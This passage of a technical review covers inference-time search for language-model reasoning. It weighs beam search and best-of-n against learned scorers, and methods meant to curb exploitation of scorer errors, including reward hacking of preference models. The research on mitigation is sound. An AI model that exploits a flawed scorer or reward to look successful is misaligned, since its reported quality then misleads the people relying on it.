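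Their beam search ranked text by the generator's own likelihood and used no learned scorer. The finding therefore extends the old problem of wide likelihood beams to reasoning models, but it isn't evidence that search exploited a process reward model.

A majority vote of 8 solutions did better than a beam of width 8 in 24 of 28 reported comparisons, which covered seven models on four test sets. Voting tied in two and did worse in two. The largest gap was for Qwen3-235B on AIME 2024, where the beam scored 33.3% and voting scored 83.3%. Voting also benefits from combining several final answers, so the gaps don't isolate the harm from widening the beam.

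Agarwal and colleagues also say that the best strategy doesn't depend on problem difficulty, which seems to contradict the results on PaLM 2. But they chose mainly between greedy decoding, majority voting and voting among the shortest or longest traces. None of these uses a learned scorer, so their recommendation isn't evidence about whether scorer-guided search does better on hard problems.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Is Not a Race*, guided beam search with a process reward model, but this didn't consistently beat methods without one on long reasoning. The expected quality of the steps either peaked and then fell, or fell from the start. A search that always continues to the end will therefore choose among worse steps in its later rounds.

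Their remedy is to stop at the detected peak. The method converts each step's score into a *z-score*, its distance from a local average measured in standard deviations. If recent scores average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a score of 0.60 has a z-score of −2. The z-score makes such a drop easier to recognise than the raw score does, because the usual size of score changes can differ between problems. Zhang and colleagues found that stopping this way beat both ordinary scorer-guided beam search and the methods without a scorer, on several mathematics tests and with models of different sizes.

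Stopping early is a plausible remedy because further reasoning can turn a correct intermediate answer into a wrong one. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports this in a comparison of ten stopping methods on five models and eight tasks. But stopping doesn't always save as much as it seems to. Some models kept reasoning in the part of the output meant for the final answer, so counting only the tokens before the stop would understate the number of tokens used.

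Early pruning can still work if the search prunes only once and keeps enough candidates. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) describes a test that generated 64 candidate first steps, scored them with a process reward model and continued only the best 16. This maintained accuracy across several reasoning models while using less than 30% of the original computing budget. For Qwen3-8B, average accuracy rose by 1.1%.

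This seems to conflict with the weak scores for early steps in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search*, but the scorer's task was easier here. It only had to leave enough good openings among 16, and it couldn't discard anything later. The openings could also be long, and accuracy fell when the researchers cut them to 256 tokens, probably because the scorer had too little reasoning to judge. A weak early signal can be good enough for one lenient round of pruning, even if ten rounds would lose the good paths, as in the searches that Yu and colleagues studied.

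### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Checking only the final answer has its own weakness, because an automatic check will accept a correct answer reached by a wrong method. For example, a student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct.

*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* reports that some correct answers lacked enough supporting reasoning, and that reasoning that was stopped early tended to justify the answer less well. A search could therefore keep its accuracy while its explanations got worse. The paper uses a judge to score the justifications, which is less certain than checking against a known answer.

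Lucky guesses raise coverage more than they raise the accuracy of a single returned answer. On a four-option question, eight random guesses include the right option 90% of the time. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search* uses the gap between coverage and accuracy as evidence that the generator writes correct solutions that the scorer fails to rank highly. On its multiple-choice science questions from the MMLU benchmark, coverage was 90.2% with eight solutions, while best-of-8 got 74.0% right. Some of that gap may come from lucky guesses that the scorer correctly ranked low. Guessing matters much less on AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

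The weakness can also affect the scorer. A value model trained on final answers learns from labels that count a lucky solution as a success. If a flawed shortcut often leads to the right answer, the value model learns to score it highly, and the final check counts the result as correct. Neither the score nor the measured accuracy would reveal the mistake. A process reward model trained on careful step labels could catch it, but someone would have to read the steps to confirm that it did.

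## Methods that limit exploitation of the scorer

Any learned scorer will have some errors that a wide search can exploit, so developers have also looked for ways to reduce the harm those errors cause. They can limit how strongly the search optimises the score, lower scores that are likely to be inflated, select candidates less strictly by score, or train the generator differently. Much of the evidence comes from best-of-n and may not apply to beam search, which selects at every step.

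| Method | What it changes | Search used in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning the pool size | Search strength | Best-of-n |
| Penalising unfamiliar answers | Score | Best-of-n |
| Expanding uncertain prefixes more | Continuations per prefix | Beam search with a process reward model |
| Sampling with backtracking | Selection | Compared with stepwise selection at b = 1 |
| Adding a term to the training loss | Generator | Beam search on likelihood |

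### Choosing how hard to search

The simplest method, which works for any search, is to run the search at several widths on a set of test prompts, score the results with a held-out judge or an answer key, and keep the best width. This takes little compute with best-of-n, because one batch of 1,000 scored answers also contains the data for every smaller pool. Beam search needs a new run at each width, because pruning determines what the generator writes next.

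The test set also has to be fairly large. If two widths differ by 2 points in accuracy, and only one of them is right on a fifth of the problems, it takes about 2,000 problems for the difference to reach two standard errors. The optimiser's curse applies here too: the width that wins the comparison probably did so partly by chance, so its accuracy needs to be measured again on new prompts.

For best-of-n, Khalaf and colleagues replace this trial and error with an equation. Let q(u) be the average true quality of answers at percentile u of the proxy ranking. With the winner's density from the KL derivation, the average quality of best-of-n is the integral of q(u)·n·u^(n−1). Quality peaks where the slope of that average is zero:

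∫ q(u) · (1 + n log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0.

Their algorithm, *HedgeTune*, estimates q from answers that have both a proxy score and a true-quality rating, then solves for n.

In their toy example, q(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), so the best answers are at the 92nd percentile of the proxy ranking and quality falls to zero at the top of the ranking. With n candidates, average quality is proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)), which peaks at n = √156, or about 12.5. If the best answers have a quality of 1, the average is 0.19 with one candidate, 0.68 with 12, 0.27 with 100 and 0.03 with 1,000.

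Average quality in very large pools depends on the top of the ranking, so if q is falling as u approaches 1, average quality must eventually fall as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues' condition for a peak also requires q to be rising at the very bottom of the ranking, but this describes values of n near 0, and a real pool starts at n = 1. If the best answers were at the 10th percentile, both conditions could hold, but adding a second candidate would already lower average quality. The solver can also return the wrong peak when there are several, as in the earlier example where quality recovered by n = 100.

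Collecting the ratings takes the most work. About 63% of best-of-1,000 winners come from the top 0.1% of the ranking, but a random sample of 1,000 rated answers contains on average only one answer from that range. Tuning for large pools therefore requires extra ratings of top-scoring answers. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a language model or a larger reward model could supply them, but that model's errors would then affect the choice of n.

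The number of candidates, n, must be a whole number, which gives only coarse control when n is small. Going from one candidate to two raises the winner's average percentile from 50 to 67. *Best-of-Poisson* gives finer control by drawing a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adding 1 and using the result as n. At μ = 0.5, 61% of prompts get a single candidate, and the average percentile is 57. When scores are expressed as percentiles, the method's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score. It therefore raises the proxy score efficiently, but it doesn't correct the scorer. In the experiments, true quality still rose and then fell as μ grew.

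*Soft best-of-n* keeps the pool size fixed and returns a candidate with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). With λ = 0 all candidates are equally likely, and with a very large λ the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. Raising λ helps as long as, among the candidates the method is likely to return, those with higher scores also tend to be better.

Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. They altered the scores so that the ranking was wrong only among the top 5%. From about n = 50, soft selection with a tuned λ did 10% better than best-of-n, measured by the chance of clearly beating a random summary. With trained preference models, soft selection with a tuned λ also reached the peak quality without declining afterwards.

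HedgeTune's equation for n assumes that the generator samples complete answers independently, so it can't be used to set a beam width, and choosing the width still requires the trial runs.

### Penalising distance from the base distribution

A penalty on KL divergence produces the exponential weights described earlier, e^(score/β). With β = 1, a 5-point lead multiplies an answer's weight by 148, so one badly inflated score can still dominate.

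*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) describes a stricter alternative by Huang and colleagues, which penalises the χ² divergence, defined as the average of P_selected/P_base over the returned answers, minus 1. Weights then grow only in proportion to how far a score exceeds a threshold, and answers below the threshold get no weight. An answer 6 points above the threshold gets six times the weight of an answer 1 point above it.

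In the earlier heavy-tail example, the altered generator had a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats, but its χ² divergence is about 100,000.

According to Yu, Wu and Block, quality under this method doesn't fall as n grows, but for most generators and scorers the method struggles to beat best-of-n at its best n. They attribute this to the penalty, which treats all unusual answers alike, whether or not the scorer misjudges them. Block co-wrote both papers, which makes the criticism more credible.

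A simpler penalty for beam search is to add the generator's log-probability to each prefix's score. This adds almost no computation, and it helped in the Leblond team's translation experiments. Too much weight on likelihood brings back the problems of likelihood search, including empty translations.

### Subtracting the scorer's uncertainty

Another approach estimates how uncertain each score is and ranks candidates by

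score − λ × uncertainty.

*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) gives a case where an uncertainty penalty could help. A process reward model scored a wrong step of an unfamiliar kind at 0.85 and a correct, familiar step at 0.76. If the uncertainties were 0.20 and 0.05, subtracting λ times the uncertainty from each score would give 0.65 and 0.71 at λ = 1. The correct step would rank first at any λ above 0.6.

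The correction works only if the wrong step has the larger uncertainty. If both uncertainties were 0.05, no value of λ would reverse the order. And if the unfamiliar step were the correct one, the same penalty would put the wrong step first.

One way to estimate uncertainty is to train several scorers and measure how much their scores for each candidate differ. The search can rank candidates by the average score, the average minus a multiple of the standard deviation, or the lowest score.

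Averaging several scorers reduces the errors that differ between them but leaves the ones they share. Suppose each scorer's error has a variance of 1 and any two scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.5. The average of five scorers then has an error variance of 0.6, and adding more scorers cannot bring it below 0.5. If true quality also has a variance of 1 and both quality and errors are normally distributed, the winner of best-of-100 has an average quality of 1.77 with one scorer, 1.98 with five and at most 2.05 with any number.

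Disagreement between scorers doesn't reveal errors they all share. If all five scorers overrate padded answers by the same amount, the standard deviation of their scores doesn't change. *Helping or Herding?*, by Eisenstein and colleagues and cited by Khalaf and colleagues, reports in its subtitle that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Scorers of different kinds, like those in the translation ensemble that human raters preferred, are less likely to share errors than copies of one model trained with different random seeds.

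Five scorers also require five times as many calls. In the earlier ten-step search with b = 4 and m = 8, the number rises from 320 to 1,600.

### Detecting unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block's method, *caution*, estimates uncertainty without a second scorer. They train a small network to predict the activity of a layer inside a preference model on ordinary answers from the generator. The network should predict well for answers like those in its training data and badly for strange ones. They use its squared prediction error as the uncertainty and subtract it from the score.

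They tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator and pools of up to 512 complete answers. They trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K training questions. Most of BIG-Bench Hard, the third test set, is not mathematical. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any pool size, then the accuracy at n = 512, in per cent.

| Ranking by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
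| Preference model alone | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Uncertainty penalty alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline. The paper describes accuracy as improving monotonically with n, but its table shows a fall from 82.6% to 81.1%. The paper also reports a 15.5% gain over the preference model's final accuracy, but this compares the new method at its best pool size with the old method at its worst. At n = 512 for both, the gain is still large, at 9.6 points.

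The result in the second row is harder to explain as a correction to the preference model, because the method doesn't use that model's score. It chooses the most ordinary-looking answer, and it beat the preference model on all three tests and the combination on the two harder ones. Yu, Wu and Block argue that on unfamiliar problems the preference model's errors outweigh the useful information in its scores.

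Part of the penalty's benefit may come from formatting. In one example from the paper, the answer the preference model scored highest out of 1,000 was wordy and wrong, and lacked the required line with the final answer. The penalty moved it down to 996th place. A penalty that favours the usual format should help on school arithmetic, where correct solutions look much alike. It could hurt in creative writing, or on any problem where the best answer is unusual.

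The penalty improved accuracy, which was not very sensitive to the penalty's exact weight. On GSM8K, accuracy at n = 512 was 71.2% without the penalty, 80.2% with a weight of 0.6 and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8. A small network that predicted better overall gave worse results, probably because it also predicted strange answers well and so couldn't flag them.

The method needs prompts but no new human labels, and calculating the penalty takes about as much computation as scoring the answer. The tests covered only complete answers. In a beam search, the small network would need training on prefixes, and the prefixes at early steps might be too short to look unusual.

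### Uncertainty inside a beam search

*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* reports results from beam search at a width of 4. It measures uncertainty by scoring the same text repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off and taking the variance of the scores. The paper finds that process reward models become more uncertain and much less accurate on unfamiliar reasoning steps. It also proves, within its theoretical model, that a search which ignores this uncertainty must lose some reward, and that accounting for it can reduce the loss.

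*Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, reports a negative result that suggests uncertainty estimates are hard to use against exploitation in practice. The method uses a model trained to predict when a process reward model is unreliable, and the search generates more continuations from uncertain prefixes to try to resolve the uncertainty. With instruction-tuned generators, the method only matched standard beam search. With generators trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, it did worse than standard beam search as the amount of compute increased.

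The uncertainty model worked well on held-out text similar to its training data. But the paper concludes that search leads to unfamiliar text, where both the uncertainty model and the scorer it is supposed to check fail.

Extra continuations may also worsen the problem through the optimiser's curse. If the continuations are equally good and their scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.20, the highest-scoring of 4 is overrated by 0.21 on average, and the highest-scoring of 16 by 0.35. Without a penalty, more exploration creates more chances for a large scoring error in the regions where the scorer's errors are largest.

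*Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) uses uncertainty to prune redundant candidates and then to divide the continuations among the survivors. To keep the method stable across datasets, it rescales uncertainty in every round so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Uncertainties of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 therefore become the same values as 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The rescaled values are enough to divide a fixed budget, but they can't be used to detect a round in which every prefix is unfamiliar.

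### Sampling in proportion to the score

Always picking the highest-scoring prefix is fragile because a small scoring error can reverse the choice. If two prefixes have true values of 0.50 and 0.49, a 3% error in one score can make the search always pick the worse one. Sampling in proportion to the score would pick each about half the time, with or without the error.

Proportional sampling has a greater advantage over best-of-n when an answer is rare and badly overrated. If one answer in 1,000 scores ten times as high as the rest, proportional sampling returns such an answer about 1% of the time, however much computation it uses. Best-of-1,000 returns one 63% of the time, and a larger pool raises that rate.

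If every score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the correct value, sampling in proportion to the scores changes the probability of any choice by at most a factor of (1 + ε)², while maximising has no such limit. However, sampling makes less use of a good scorer. Given two prefixes with correct values of 0.9 and 0.1, it picks the worse one 10% of the time. Sampling also gives less protection if the weights are exponentials of the score, because a score that is 10 points too high then multiplies the weight by about 22,000, and the result is close to maximising again.

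*Particle resampling* applies this idea to a whole beam. The search keeps n prefixes, called particles, and extends each by one step. It then draws n survivors at random from the extended prefixes, with replacement, so a high-scoring prefix can survive as several copies. Puri and colleagues present a method of this kind that uses exponential weights. Khalaf and colleagues describe it as similar to soft best-of-n over reasoning steps.

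In the tree with three openings, exponential weights with λ = 1 give C a 25% chance at each draw, so C has a 68% chance of keeping at least one place over four draws.

Resampling can still let an overrated prefix take over most of the places if it counts the same error repeatedly. Suppose one of 16 prefixes has a score inflated by 1 point and its continuations inherit the inflation. If every round uses the full score as the weight, with λ = 1, that prefix's share of the places grows from 6% to roughly 57% after three rounds. Weighting each continuation by the ratio of its new weight to its parent's counts the inflation only once, so the share stays near 15%.

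### Sampling with backtracking

Small errors in a value model can build up over a long answer even when each step is sampled in proportion to its estimated value. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* illustrates this with strings of the letters a, b and c, where any string without a c is correct. The value model is exact except that it overrates prefixes ending in a, say by 10%. Stepwise sampling then picks the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. In a 100-letter string this adds about 2 extra a's, less than half a standard deviation. In a 10,000-letter string it adds 238, or nearly 5 standard deviations, so the output is far from what it should be. Every string here is still correct, but the same build-up would lower quality if the overrated choices were worse.

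The paper's sampler, called VGB, can delete its latest step as well as add one. From any prefix it chooses at random among these moves:

- Add a step, with weight equal to the generator's probability for that step times the value of the longer prefix.
- Go back one step, with weight equal to the value of the current prefix.

When the value model overrates a prefix, the sampler enters it more often but is also more likely to backtrack from it, and the two effects cancel. Suppose openings A and B are equally likely and each has one completion worth 1, but the value model scores A at 3 and B at 1. Without backtracking, the sampler returns A's completion 75% of the time. With backtracking, it enters A three times as often as B, but backtracks from A 75% of the time and from B only 50% of the time. If it runs for long enough, it spends equal time at the two completions, which is the correct distribution.

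The tested version saves time by stopping at the first finished answer. In this example, it returns A's completion 60% of the time, which is still an error but a smaller one than 75%. The paper notes that this shortcut can bias the results.

The full method can get as close as desired to the target distribution when the final rewards are exact and every estimated value is within a constant factor of the true value. The number of moves this takes grows roughly as H³, where H is the number of steps in an answer, and a modification reduces it to H². For a 100-step answer, H² is 10,000, whereas generating the answer straight through takes 100 moves. Under a weaker assumption about average errors, the guarantee covers only how likely the sampler is to produce typical good answers.

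The condition on final rewards matters most when those rewards come from a preference model, because backtracking can correct errors in the prefix values but reproduces the preference model's own errors exactly. It would give opening C's overrated completion the full weight of its inflated score.

The tests were small. On strings of 32 balanced brackets, VGB gave a better combination of accuracy and variety than the stepwise baselines, including blockwise search with b = 1, with a similar number of calls to the generator. In generating test cases for Python code, VGB matched the intended distribution of lengths better than sampling without backtracking, and the differences on two other measures were within the error. According to the paper, these benefits largely require more computation. None of the tests used a preference model or compared VGB with a wide beam.

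### Changing how the generator learns

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Optimism Correction*, try to make likelihood-based beam search safer by changing the model's training. They start from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. They argue that beam search favours tokens whose values the model overestimates because its training data contained few similar examples.

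At each position, a language model gives every token a raw number, its *logit*, and converts the logits into probabilities. The method subtracts

λ × log(sum of e^logit over all tokens)

from the training loss, averaged over positions in the worked solutions. With λ = 0.2 in the main experiments, this rewards the model for high logits on text it should trust.

Why the method works is less clear than the theory suggests. Adding the same constant to every logit at a position would lower the loss without changing any probability, so it couldn't affect the beam. But the extra term raises the logits of likely tokens more than those of unlikely ones. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, one such update with step size 1 raises the top token's probability from 67% to 76%. The method may therefore work mainly by making the model more confident on text like the worked solutions.

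These are the results, in per cent correct, for Qwen2.5-7B after training on about 10,000 solutions. The beam width is 5. GaoKao is a set of Chinese university entrance questions in English.

| Test set | Ordinary training, greedy | Ordinary training, beam | Extra term, greedy | Extra term, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.3 | 54.7 | 86.7 | 87.9 |
| MATH-500 | 56.0 | 41.4 | 53.4 | 60.4 |
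| GaoKao | 51.9 | 28.6 | 49.1 | 51.4 |

The extra term improved beam search by 19 to 33 points, but most of that gain only recovered points that beam search had lost. Compared with greedy decoding after ordinary training, beam search with the extra term scored 0.6 points higher on GSM8K and 4.4 higher on MATH-500, but 0.5 lower on GaoKao.

The method adds no computation during the search, but it can weaken the model in other uses. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on a smaller set of 2,800 solutions, the extra term raised beam accuracy on GSM8K from 52.5% to 75.4% but lowered greedy accuracy from 76.3% to 69.4%. Ordinary training with greedy decoding therefore still gave that model its highest accuracy.
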